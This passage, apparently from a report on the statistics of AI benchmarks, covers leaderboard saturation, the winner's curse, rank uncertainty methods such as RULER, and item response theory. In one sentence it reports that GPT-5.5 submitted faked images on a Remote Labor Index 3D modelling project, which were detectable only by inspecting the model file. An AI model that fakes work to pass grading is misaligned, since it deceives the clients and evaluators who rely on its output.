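Using the full item count wouldn't fix the labels. Among five equally good models with independent errors, chance alone would put the first and fifth about 1.6 standard errors apart on average, which gives an index of about 0.07. So a benchmark that couldn't separate its leaders at all would usually get a "low" label. The gap in standard errors is easier to interpret than either version of the index.

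The formula also fails to account for the second condition, closeness to the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its top models score only about 79%, so by the paper's definition it has stagnated. MATH-500 is saturated under the same definition, with its top five models scoring between 98.2% and 99.2%.

### Results on 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues collected leaderboard scores for 60 text benchmarks, taking many of the scores from the reports that developers publish with new models. The saturation index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks, including 14 for which it was at least 0.9.

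Those counts depend heavily on the use of the square root of the item count. With the full item count, every index would fall, and only 11 of the 60 benchmarks would keep the same label. The order of the benchmarks changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The study is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for estimating how many are saturated.

The researchers also looked for features that might protect a benchmark from saturation. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks. The index was at least 0.7 for 43% of benchmarks released in the past two years and 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. Age did have one of the most consistent effects in a regression that included the other features, so it probably matters, but the study can't show why. Developers may have tuned their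 models to the older tests, or the older tests may be easier.

Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the index itself depends on the number of items. Scores of 92% and 89% give an index of 0.95 on a test with 100 items and 0.59 on one with 10,000. Larger tests do separate models better, but the standard error formula already implies this, so the result adds little new evidence.

Private benchmarks were saturated about as often as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, far too few to rule out a benefit from privacy. Even if privacy cut a benchmark's chance of saturation from 48% to 24%, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four were saturated.

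Benchmarks that ask for open-ended answers don't seem to stay useful for longer than those that offer a fixed set of options. The 31 open-ended benchmarks were about as saturated as the 28 with fixed options, and the two groups were similar in age.

Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. One of the paper's examples is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. But models have improved quickly since the paper came out. Agarwal and Jain list a score of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, while the best score they found on ARC-AGI-3 was 30.2%.

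### Retiring and replacing benchmarks

Composite leaderboards now replace their tests often. These are the main changes that Artificial Analysis made to its index in 2026:

| Month | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| January | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| June | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| September | GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA |
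| October | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, SciCode, AA-LCR, GDPval-AA | HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (hard subset), Terminal-Bench-Science, FrontierCode 2.0 |

AIME 2025 had been in the index for only five months. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it dropped IFBench because the benchmark was saturated and no longer separated the leading models well enough. Some other benchmarks were removed for different reasons.

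Harder tests lower scores but don't necessarily separate the top models. After the January update, the top score fell from 73 to 50, but the top three models were still within two points of each other, at 50, 49 and 48, as the news site The Decoder reported. With the same number of items, the standard error is also about 3.6 times as large for a score of 50% as for a score of 98%.

Dropping the items that every leading model gets right, as Artificial Analysis did with CritPt v2, widens the gaps between models but adds no evidence. If two models get 980 and 960 of 1,000 items right, dropping 900 that every leading model solves changes their scores from 98% and 96% to 80% and 60%. The lead grows from 2 percentage points to 20, but it is still 20 items. If these were the first and fifth models, the saturation index would fall from 0.80 to 0.37. Removing such items saves money, which a benchmark's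 makers could spend on new, harder ones.

A new test can also be too hard. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent at launch succeeded on six projects (2.5%), so every score was close to zero and the test could hardly separate the agents.

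That changed as models improved. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. That lead was about 2.5 standard errors, but Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the others only $50, because its tokens cost more.

The gap at the top was much larger in the results Anthropic published in November with its new model:

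| Model | Remote Labor Index | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable 5.2's lead is about 4.8 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Second and third place are one project apart, so they are effectively tied.

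Other new tests in Anthropic's table separate the leaders less clearly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and GPT-6 Astra 68.1%. The test has 70 tasks, so that 6.5-point lead is less than one standard error if the scores are independent. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 53.9% and Fable 5.2 second with 51.4%.

Realistic tests like the Remote Labor Index are also expensive to mark. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human graders with AI ones. The AI graders ranked the models roughly correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model file and checking the geometry. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that people know much more about raising scores than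 about building meaningful tests for the strongest models.

### When saturation means mastery

Saturation isn't always a problem. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined skill, top scores near the ceiling can mean that models have mastered that skill.

MATH-500 is a plausible case. The best model in the paper's data, OpenAI's o3, missed four of the 500 problems, and the fifth-best missed nine. These are few enough that someone could check each one by hand to see whether the model or the answer key was wrong. Testing the models on new problems of the same kind would also help, because Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known issue with MATH-500. If the models did equally well on those, there would be little reason to doubt that they had mastered this type of mathematics.

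The order of those five models would still be close to meaningless. The average gap between adjacent models was a quarter of a point, or about a third of a standard error. If the true gaps were that small, two tests like MATH-500 would rank an adjacent pair in opposite orders almost half the time.

Whether a model has mastered a task also depends on how reliable it needs to be. Even the nearly perfect models in Kelly and colleagues' study sometimes failed one of four related prompts, which would matter to someone automating thousands of simple tasks.

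A high score on a benchmark also does not show that a model can do the job the benchmark is meant to represent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although the two models in the title lead its index of AI capabilities.

A benchmark that the best models have mastered can still be useful for comparing weaker ones. On MMLU-Pro, which Artificial Analysis dropped in January, Sarvam-105B scored 81.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 91.6%. The near-tie at the top of MATH-500 is also useful to someone who only needs help with problems like the ones in that benchmark, because the cheapest of the five models will probably be good enough.

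## Choosing a winner among many models

A confidence interval for a single score assumes that someone picked the model before seeing the results. But a leaderboard's top model is picked for having the highest score, and high scores are partly due to luck. Its score therefore tends to overstate its true performance, a problem known as the winner's curse.

### Ten equally good models

Suppose ten models each have a true accuracy of 80% and take a test with 500 items, so each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected highest score is

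$$80\% + 1.54 \times 1.8 \approx 82.8\%$$

The figure of 1.54 is the average of the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. It would be 0.56 for two models and 2.51 for a hundred, so the overstatement grows with the number of models. The highest and lowest scores among the ten models would differ by 5.5 points on average, even though the models are equally good.

The usual 95% interval for the winner's score also misses the true accuracy too often. It misses whenever the highest of the ten scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, which happens with probability $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or 22%.

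Real models tend to get the same items wrong, which reduces the overstatement, because luck that raises every score equally doesn't help any model win. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the overstatement is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, it would fall from 2.8 points to 1.9.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes an interval for the winner's true score that accounts for the winner being chosen because it scored highest. Models far behind the leader had almost no chance of winning, so the method widens the interval mainly to account for close rivals. With ten models, the margin could grow from 1.96 standard errors to at most 2.8, or from 3.5 points to 5.0 in the example. If the leader is far ahead, the interval shrinks to the ordinary one.

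Even a correct interval for the winner's score doesn't show that the winner is the best model, because that also depends on how good its rivals are. *SOTA or Luck?* simulates testing two models, with true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5%, on 500 tasks. The worse model came first 43% of the time, and the winner's score was on average 1.2 points above its true accuracy.

### How RULER works

The same paper proposes RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), a method that uses the response matrix to estimate how the scores and ranks might have differed with other tasks of the same kind.

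RULER first draws tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, a procedure called a bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, but RULER draws only $N^{0.9}$ from a benchmark of $N$ tasks, which is 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500. Each model keeps its real results on the tasks drawn, so the sample preserves the tendency of models to fail on the same tasks.

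The computer then ranks the models on the drawn tasks. It takes the model in each position and subtracts its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks. After 5,000 repetitions, the estimated inflation at position $k$ is

$$\hat b(k) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \text{average difference at position } k$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks drawn. On SWE-bench Verified, the model that came first in a draw scored about 1.5 points higher on those tasks than on the full benchmark. Smaller samples are noisier and exaggerate the inflation, so RULER multiplies this by $\sqrt{268/500}$, or 0.73, and gets 1.12 points.

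In an ordinary bootstrap, every draw favors the leader because of its advantage on the full benchmark, which may itself be luck. Drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark has adds noise, which makes that advantage matter less.

The researchers tested the corrections on 100 simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true accuracy. Before correction, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. An ordinary bootstrap correction reduced this bias to 0.46 points, and RULER reduced it to 0.21. The typical error in the winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because a correction for the winner's curse can't remove ordinary sampling error.

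The same draws also show how often each model finishes in each position. RULER's default rank interval leaves out roughly the best 10% and the worst 10% of a model's finishes, which makes it narrower than the 95% interval that statisticians usually report.

Finally, RULER groups the models into tiers. It goes down the leaderboard and adds models to a tier as long as all their rank intervals share at least one rank. Suppose four models have intervals of 1–3, 2–5, 3–6 and 4–7. The first three models share rank 3 and form a tier. The fourth starts a new tier, even though its interval overlaps with those of the second and third models.

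### Results on SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 173 entries, each combining a model with a scaffold. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%. RULER gives tied entries the average adjustment for the positions they share, which was 0.90 points here.

| Entry | Score | Adjusted score | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| live-SWE with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1 to 6 |
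| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1 to 6 |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1 to 7 |
| live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2 to 13 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3 to 15 |

The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry in 26.4%. The leaderboard therefore gives almost no reason to prefer any of these three over the others. Both leaders use the same Claude model, so a clear winner between them would mostly have shown which scaffold was better.

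The leading tier has 13 entries, but it grows to 15 with 90% rank intervals, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%. RULER rescales its score adjustment to the full 500 tasks but doesn't do the same for the ranks, so the rank intervals reflect the larger uncertainty of a 268-task test.

When the researchers allowed for correlation between results on tasks from the same software project, the leading tier shrank to four entries, but the estimated inflation hardly changed. This does not show that the other nine entries are clearly worse, because 12 projects are very few for this kind of check. The check also used the noise level of the full benchmark, which alone would narrow the intervals.

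The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the 0.90 points by which RULER estimates that luck inflated the leaders' scores. This comparison is rough, since the previous record probably also benefited from luck. The paired standard error of the gap between the new and old leaders would be a better test of a particular record. Given their median, the 13 increases must add up to more than five points, so there could have been real progress over the year even if many of the individual records were luck.

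### Results on other benchmarks

The researchers applied RULER to 14 benchmarks in all, using results published between August 2024 and April 2026. These six show the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.30% | 43.43% | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 65.93% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 98.07% | 1 |
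| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 79.71% | 2 |
| LiveBench, all tasks | 318 | 81 | 77.56% | 77.44% | 1 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 82.93% | 19 |

The adjustment was more than a point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The two largest adjustments were on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks: Tau2 Airline, which tests customer service, and the instruction-following part of LiveBench.

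Only two benchmarks had a single leader. On the combined LiveBench tasks, the leader came first in 99% of the draws and was still alone in its tier with 95% intervals. On Tau2 Telecom, the leader came first in 94% of the draws, but a second model joined its tier with 90% intervals. Allowing results to be correlated within each of three types of customer problem lowered the Tau2 Telecom leader's share of first places to 75.5%.

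To test the score adjustments, the researchers split each benchmark's tasks randomly in half. They ranked the models on one half, adjusted the scores and compared them with the models' scores on the other half. Over 200 splits and all 14 benchmarks, the adjustments reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. This is good evidence that the method works on average, because the second half had no influence on which model won. The errors would be smaller on a full leaderboard, though, because halving the number of tasks makes the inflation about 1.4 times as large.

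The correction worked less well on some benchmarks. On LiveBench instruction following, the winner's score was still 3.2 points too high after the correction. On Tau2 Telecom, the correction moved the score from 0.2 points too high to 0.4 points too low. RULER can overcorrect when the leader is clearly ahead, because then there is little inflation to remove.

The results also depend on the size of the draws. Using $N^{0.4}$ tasks instead of the default $N^{0.9}$ would raise the adjustment for first place from 1.12 to 1.91 points on SWE-bench Verified, and from 0.12 to 2.58 on the combined LiveBench tasks. The default gave the smallest adjustment on all 14 benchmarks. Small draws work better when many models are tied and worse when one is well ahead, but nobody knows in advance which is true of a leaderboard.

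A larger benchmark would reduce the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks. The researchers estimate that a leaderboard like SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to reduce the expected inflation to one point and about 2,500 to reduce it to half a point.

### Sets of possible winners

To find which models might be the best without ranking every model, one can use a method called multiple comparisons with the best (MCB). It produces a set of models that should contain the truly best one 95% of the time. A model is excluded only if it trails another by more than chance can explain, using a threshold that accounts for the number of models compared.

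In the example with ten equally good models, a model would have to be about 6.1 points behind the leader to drop out. For two models picked in advance, a one-sided test would need a gap of only 4.2 points.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* applied MCB to its simulations of the Open LLM Leaderboard, in which the reported winner was truly the best model 0% to 58% of the time. The 95% sets contained the best model as often as they should, but they held between 8 and 35 models. Such a set is still useful to a buyer, who could start with its cheapest models.

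"Best" doesn't have to mean the highest average. Painsky (2025), in *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm*, defines it as the algorithm most likely to come first on a new dataset. If the leader won a share $\hat p$ of $n$ datasets, the set includes every algorithm whose share is within

$$D = 2 \times 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

of the leader's, provided $n$ is large. Suppose A won 40 of 100 datasets, B won 25 and C won 20. Then $D$ is 19 percentage points, so B stays in the set and C drops out.

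This definition suits someone who cares only about coming first. It can mislead on a leaderboard with many versions of the same model, because near-identical versions split the wins. A weaker model with no similar versions could then win more often than any of them.

### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build rank intervals by testing every pair of models. For a leaderboard with $M$ models,

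$$\text{best rank} = 1 + \text{number of models significantly better}$$

$$\text{worst rank} = M - \text{number of models significantly worse}$$

If model A is one of ten models, and two of the others are significantly better than it and five are significantly worse, A's rank is between 3 and 5. Testing each pair of models directly can separate more of them than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, which is how Arena calculates its rank spread.

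Running this many tests would produce some false positives by chance, so Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction, which sets stricter thresholds. With nine rivals, the smallest p-value must be below a ninth of the allowed error rate, the next below an eighth, and so on.

The correction can control the error rate for each model's interval separately or for all the intervals together. Someone who picks a model after seeing the ranking needs the second kind, for the same reason that an ordinary interval fails for the winner's score. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023), an earlier paper by Neuhof and Benjamini, proves that pairwise tests can provide it. If the chance of even one false result among all the pairs is at most 5%, all the rank intervals are correct together at least 95% of the time.

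The width of the rank intervals depends on what the tests treat as a sample. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 models on MMLU, with 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt, or 570,000 answers per model. Each model's interval contained one rank when they treated every answer as a separate observation. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth.

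Treating the prompts as the sample again gave a clear ranking, so the choice of subjects mattered more than the prompts' wording. A company that wants a model for a subject MMLU doesn't cover should trust the intervals based on subjects. But these intervals are valid only for each model considered separately, so they are too narrow for someone who picks the top model after seeing the ranking.

With 570,000 answers, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin, such as two points, and counting one model as better only if there is good evidence that its lead exceeds the margin.

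Simpler methods can fail when models are tied, because a correct rank interval has to include every rank the tied models share. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini found that intervals from an ordinary bootstrap did so only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their pairwise method. This matters at the top of leaderboards, where near-ties are common.

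That paper also describes a way to predict where a model will rank on a new task. The method computes the model's rank interval on each existing task, then drops the lowest lower ends and the highest upper ends. With 19 tasks, for example, the prediction could run from the second-lowest lower end to the second-highest upper end. If each task's interval has a 5% error rate, this range covers the model's rank on a new task of the same kind at least 75% of the time. Adding more tasks won't make the range much narrower if the model really is better at some tasks than at others.

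### Checking a leaderboard as results come in

All of these intervals assume that people check the results only once, after a planned number of items. Khosravi and Huo developed rank confidence sequences to control the error rate no matter how often people check.

The method works like a series of bets. For each pair of models A and B, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each item, bets a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the current total on A beating B. If only A is right, the total is multiplied by $1+\lambda$. If only B is right, it is multiplied by $1-\lambda$, and otherwise it stays the same. If A is no better than B, the total can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%.

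Suppose the gambler bets a quarter of their money each time, and A alone is right on 30 items while B alone is right on 10. The gambler then has $1.25^{30} \times 0.75^{10}$, or about 45 units, which is good evidence that A is better. Comparing many models requires a higher threshold. With 20 models, the simplest version would need 7,600 units for each pair, though Khosravi and Huo reduce this by ruling out whole orderings of the models at once.

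In a simulation of six equally good models, the new method made false claims in 1.6% of runs, compared with at least 30% for ordinary methods. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) proposes another method, whose rank intervals stay valid even when results are checked repeatedly. In the paper's tests, this method gave the narrowest intervals among the methods that achieved their stated coverage.

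Khosravi and Huo also tried their method on real results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Among the 20 highest-scoring models, it had confirmed the order of half the pairs midway through MMLU, but none midway through ARC-Challenge. By the end, it had confirmed 99% of the pairs on MMLU and 82% on ARC-Challenge. The "true" order here is the order on the full benchmark, so these figures don't show that the same models would keep their places on new questions.

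The method is useful mainly because it saves money. Most models are clearly not in the top three, so their tests can stop early. Khosravi and Huo identified the top three of 395 models on MMLU using 6.2% of the full evaluation.

The method's biggest drawback for a public leaderboard is that the list of models has to be fixed in advance. It can handle a growing number of results but not new models, which arrive constantly. It also requires the items to come in random order and every model not yet eliminated to answer each one.

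### Hidden variants

A leaderboard's operators can correct for the number of models it lists, but they may not know how many a developer tested privately. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Suppose 27 variants are all as good as a rival, and the random errors in their measured leads over it are independent. The chance that at least one variant leads the rival by at least 1.96 standard errors is $1 - 0.975^{27}$, or about 50%.

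Variants of the same model usually make similar mistakes, so 27 of them offer fewer chances to get lucky than 27 unrelated models. Yang and Chen calculate that the 27 variants could count as 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how closely their scores are correlated. To be statistically significant, a lead would then need to be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, instead of 1.64 for a single model in the same one-sided test.

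Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tried or how correlated the variants' scores are, so Yang and Chen calculate, for each level of correlation, how many variants the developer could have tried with its lead still being significant. The first-place model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors. After allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs, they find that this lead would remain significant only if the hidden variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.85. The third-place model's lead would no longer be significant if its developer had tried just three variants.

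It is hard to say whether a correlation of 0.85 is realistic. In a family of fine-tuned Qwen models, Yang and Chen measured 0.46 when they resampled individual questions but 0.92 when they resampled MMLU subjects. A developer's private variants could be more or less alike than the Qwen models. The calculation also assumes that the developer chose the variants before seeing any results. If the developer used each score to improve the next variant, the method gives no guarantee.

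### Shared tiers and biased tests

Models can differ in quality and still share a tier if the test is too small to separate them. In the simulation with true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5%, a test of 500 tasks would usually leave the two models tied.

*What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for generating stories with text, images and sound, avoids tiers for this reason. Its top two systems scored 7.749 and 7.730, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.011 to 0.050. That is consistent with no difference, but also with a lead more than twice the observed one. But each of the 12 systems built around three large models clearly beat each of the other 20, even after a correction for testing 496 pairs.

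Neighbouring tiers can be misleading too. In the example with four rank intervals, the third and fourth models are in different tiers, but their intervals overlap at ranks 4 to 6. Someone choosing between two models should look at the direct comparison between them.

None of these methods corrects for biased questions or scoring. If leaked answers lift a model's score from 70% to 73%, that model ranks above a better one that scores 71%. With 10,000 items, the lead is more than three standard errors, so these methods could easily lead to the wrong choice. Adding more items with the same share of leaked answers would only make the result look more certain.

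## Item response theory: estimating ability and question quality together

An average score weights every question equally, even though a question that every model gets right doesn't help separate them. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, uses the response matrix to estimate each model's ability and each question's properties, such as difficulty. It has to estimate these together because a model's estimated ability depends on which questions it solved, and a question's estimated difficulty depends on which models solved it.

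### From one parameter to four

The simplest version gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly if its ability equals the item's difficulty. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher and 95% if it is three units higher. This is the Bradley-Terry formula that Arena uses for votes, with an item in place of the second model.

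If every language model answers every item, this one-parameter model ranks them in the same order as their average scores, because its estimate of ability depends only on how many items each one got right. It is more useful when results are missing, because it can adjust for some language models having answered harder items than others.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a$ for each item, which controls how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. As *Position* (2025) points out, two language models with the same accuracy can then get different ability estimates. For example, suppose a test has four items of difficulty 0, two with discrimination 2 and two with discrimination 0.5. If model A solves only the two items with discrimination 2 and model B solves only the other two, both score 50%, but the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is 0.86 for A and −0.86 for B.

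Item response theory can be unfair to an unusual model. An item gets high discrimination if the generally stronger models solve it and the weaker ones don't, so a model that is good at something the other strong models are bad at gets little credit for it.

The extra parameter often changes the ranking very little. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) fitted the one- and two-parameter versions to 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The two-parameter version fitted the data better, but the ability estimates from the two versions correlated at 0.995. However, the runs solved between 0.4% and 79.2% of the tasks, and with a range that wide the correlation could be high even if runs close together at the top swapped places.

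The four-parameter model adds a floor and a ceiling:

$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The guessing rate $c$ is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right, such as 0.25 on a question with four options. The upper limit $d$ is the chance that a very strong model gets it right, which might be below 1 if the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. When a model's ability $\theta$ equals the item's difficulty $b$, its chance of success is halfway between $c$ and $d$. For example, if $c$ is 0.25 and $d$ is 0.95, the chance is 60%.

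### How the software finds the parameters

The usual approach is to look for the parameters that make the observed answers most likely. If $x_{ij}$ is 1 when model $i$ got item $j$ right and 0 otherwise, the software maximizes

$$\sum_{i,j}\left[x_{ij}\log P_{ij} + (1-x_{ij})\log(1-P_{ij})\right]$$

One way to estimate abilities and item parameters together is to alternate between them. The software starts with rough ability estimates and finds the item parameters that fit them best. It then uses those parameters to update the abilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use a procedure of this kind and note that it may not find the best solution.

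Researchers also have to choose a scale, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does halving them all while doubling every discrimination. They often set the models' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 2 means two standard deviations above the average of the models tested. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that all the parameters may change if the set of models or items does.

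Some items have no finite best estimate of discrimination. If the eight best of 12 models solve an item and the other four fail it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. Researchers prevent this with priors, which penalize extreme values.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) showed how much priors matter. The researchers tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. In one check, they split the models into two halves, used one half to find the 25 most discriminating items, and used the other to re-estimate those items' discrimination. On AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination without priors and 68% with them. The drop is another case of the winner's curse, since items chosen for their high estimates tend to be overestimated,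 just as top-ranked models are.

IRT software can also fail on large benchmarks. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) used results for 2,211 models on six benchmarks. A standard IRT program failed to reach a solution on four of them. The paper's method worked on all six and was at least 41 times as fast as the best alternative.

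### One ability and independent answers

All these curves assume that a single ability explains how well a model does on every item. The mathematics and law example from earlier breaks this assumption. Two models that each score 80% on one subject and 60% on the other could get the same ability estimate, which would describe both models poorly on both subjects.

The assumption seems reasonable for some benchmarks. *Zipbench* (2026) ordered the questions on four well-known benchmarks by estimated difficulty and ran 20 models on each. Every model did well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones, with the drop coming at different points for different models. But *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) cautions that questions can be highly correlated on average and still measure several different abilities.

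A single ability score describes models' results on safety tests poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models that did better on one benchmark often did worse on another.

The second assumption is that answers are independent once ability is known, so getting one item right doesn't change the chance of getting another right. The clustered items discussed earlier can violate this assumption, which makes the standard errors too small. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) recommends checking for this with Yen's Q3, which subtracts the predicted probability from each answer and measures the correlations between items in what is left.

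Related models cause a similar problem, since researchers learn less about an item from ten versions of Llama than from ten unrelated models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) chose 114 models whose answers all had pairwise correlations below 0.8.

### Fisher information and headroom

Fisher information measures how much an item reduces uncertainty about a model's ability. With no guessing and an upper limit of 1, it is

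$$I(\theta) = a^2P(1-P)$$

Information adds up across independent items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information. An item is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of solving it. If success is almost certain, a correct answer changes the estimate very little.

Take a model with an ability of 3 and items with a discrimination of 1.5. A standard error of 0.25 requires a total of 16 units:

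| Item difficulty | Chance of success | Information | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 0.024 | about 650 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 0.10 | 158 |
| 2 | 81.8% | 0.34 | 48 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.56 | 29 |

So 29 well-matched items measure ability as precisely as about 650 easy ones. Even then, two models would have to be about 0.7 units apart for the difference to be statistically significant.

With all four parameters, the formula becomes

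$$I(\theta) = \frac{a^2(P-c)^2(d-P)^2}{(d-c)^2P(1-P)}$$

Guessing makes an item less informative, because a correct answer may be due to luck. If the items at difficulty 3 had a guessing rate of 0.25, each would provide 0.34 units of information, and the test would need 48 of them instead of 29.

A higher discrimination can make an item worse at separating the strongest models. At an ability of 3, doubling the discrimination of the item at difficulty 0 from 1.5 to 3 would cut its information from 0.024 to 0.001. The steeper curve separates models very well near an ability of 0, but it is almost flat at 3.

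A related measure, the headroom score, is the slope of an item's curve at the ability of the best model tested. If that model's ability is 3, the score is 0.016 for the item at difficulty 0 and 0.375 for the one at difficulty 3. Raising the model's ability by 0.1 would raise its chance of answering correctly by about 0.2 percentage points on the easy item and nearly 4 on the hard one.

### PSN-IRT

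Zhou and colleagues judged benchmarks using PSN-IRT, a method that fits the four-parameter model with two small neural networks. One network takes a language model's identity and outputs its ability, and the other takes an item's identity and outputs its four parameters. The formula combines these into the probability of a correct answer, and training adjusts both networks until the probabilities match the actual answers as closely as possible. The item network does not receive the question's text. Giving it a numerical summary of the text lowered prediction accuracy from 80.0% to 78.1%.

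The 12 models included eight that were strong for their time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and four weak ones, such as Vicuna 7B. They answered 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. MMLU and HellaSwag supply 58% of those items, so the single ability estimate mostly measures how well a model does on these two tests.

These are the average item properties for seven of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Discrimination | Guessing rate | Upper limit | Headroom | Information |
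|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0145 | 0.0013 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 0.27 | 1.45 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.0089 | 0.0006 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.0142 | 0.0014 |
| MATH | −0.24 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| GSM8K | −0.79 | 1.53 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.0038 | 0.0004 |
| MMLU | −0.84 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.0067 | 0.0008 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.16 | 1.28 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.0041 | 0.0005 |

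No benchmark ranked well on all six properties. MATH had the most discriminating items but almost the least information, while GPQA Diamond had the least discriminating items but the most information. Zhou and colleagues added up each benchmark's ranks, which put Chinese SimpleQA first and ARC-Challenge last.

Headroom was low on every benchmark. Even on TheoremQA, one more unit of ability would raise the best model's score by only about 1.5 points at the current slope. Multiplying each benchmark's average information per item by its number of items, then adding the results, gives about 27 units of information. If those averages describe the strongest models, 49 well-matched items like the ones in the worked example would provide as much information as all 41,871 benchmark items.

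The researchers also found that question difficulties rarely exceeded 1, while the best models had abilities well above 3. They concluded that even the hardest questions were far too easy for those models.

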